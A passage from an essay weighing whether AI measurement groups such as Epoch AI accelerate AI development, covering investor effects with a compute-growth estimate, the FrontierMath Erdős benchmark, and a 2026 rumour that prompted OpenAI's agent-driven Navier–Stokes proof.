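But other companies sell the same thing. The Information reported that one of them, Fleet, had grown from $1 million in annualised revenue late in one year to more than $60 million during the next. With demand that strong, laboratories would have found other suppliers if Mechanize had never existed. Its founders might also have worked on AI development anyway. Sevilla says he had opportunities to join major AI companies himself. Mechanize is therefore some evidence that measurement organisations can speed up AI through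 the people they train, but little evidence against open data, because its founders would have had the same skills if Epoch had kept its database private.

### Money and targets

Showing that published data caused acceleration would require finding a developer or investor who acted on the data and would otherwise have acted later or not at all. Epoch's client list shows that investors pay for its research, but not that they invest more in AI as a result. Research on reinforcement learning could just as well lead a fund to move money from one AI company to another. Published figures can also discourage investment, as DeepSeek's training cost may have done in January 2025.

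A rough calculation shows how large the effect on investors would have to be. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a lasting 1% increase in compute brings the trend forward by

365 × ln(1.01) / ln(5) ≈ 2.3 days.

With compute growing 5-fold a year, a 10% increase lets developers reach a given level about three weeks sooner. For comparison, 1% of the $500 billion planned for the Stargate data centres is $5 billion, so investors would have to spend billions more because of a chart to save developers a few days. The calculation assumes that data affect the amount of compute but not its growth rate. If they raised yearly growth from 5-fold to 5.1-fold, developers would gain another four or five days every year. Small effects on the growth rate would be nearly impossible to detect and could matter more over time.

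Developers do aim at public targets, but many of those targets would exist without Epoch AI. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős became an informal benchmark for AI. Epoch turned 68 of them into a formal test in September 2026, after AI had solved some of the others. Without FrontierMath, developers could still have measured their models against lists of open problems like these. An official benchmark with automatic scoring is more convenient to train towards and may save them some work, but it is not why they try to improve their models' mathematical ability.

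### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest case of a developer reacting to news of a rival involved no published data. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September 2026 the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of hard questions in mathematics. It started trying to solve all the open ones that day. Agents running an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, some 88 hours after the first agent started. Around 10,000 agents worked on it at once, at a cost that company executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

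The rumour was inaccurate. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a personal capacity. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account that OpenAI sent its first prompt after receiving information about this work. The two sides dispute much else, but they agree on that order of events. The order is better evidence of cause and effect than anything known about trend data.

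Even so, OpenAI might have made the attempt soon without the rumour. It says it also started because the model it had been training since 28 August was showing unprecedented ability in mathematics. A company with such a model would surely have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only weeks or months. Ding notes that news of a rival's progress should discourage investment if the rival's lead looks impossible to close, but OpenAI had good reason to think it could catch up.

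The rumour sped up a mathematical proof, but it didn't obviously speed up the development of AI. OpenAI was already training the model, and the computing power it spent on the problem was not available for other research. The result may have affected AI development more afterwards, by showing other companies what large groups of agents could do.

Secrecy also contributed to the race. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that there was a lot of confusion about which problem the rumour concerned, but he did not say which one he and Alpöge had solved. The mathematician replied that details would help the two groups avoid competing. Buckmaster had reason to be careful, since a much richer rival might have learned from the details where to look. He and Alpöge released their papers on 8 September, the day OpenAI published its proof, and he apologised for the papers' quality.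 He wrote that they had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but outside pressure had not allowed it.
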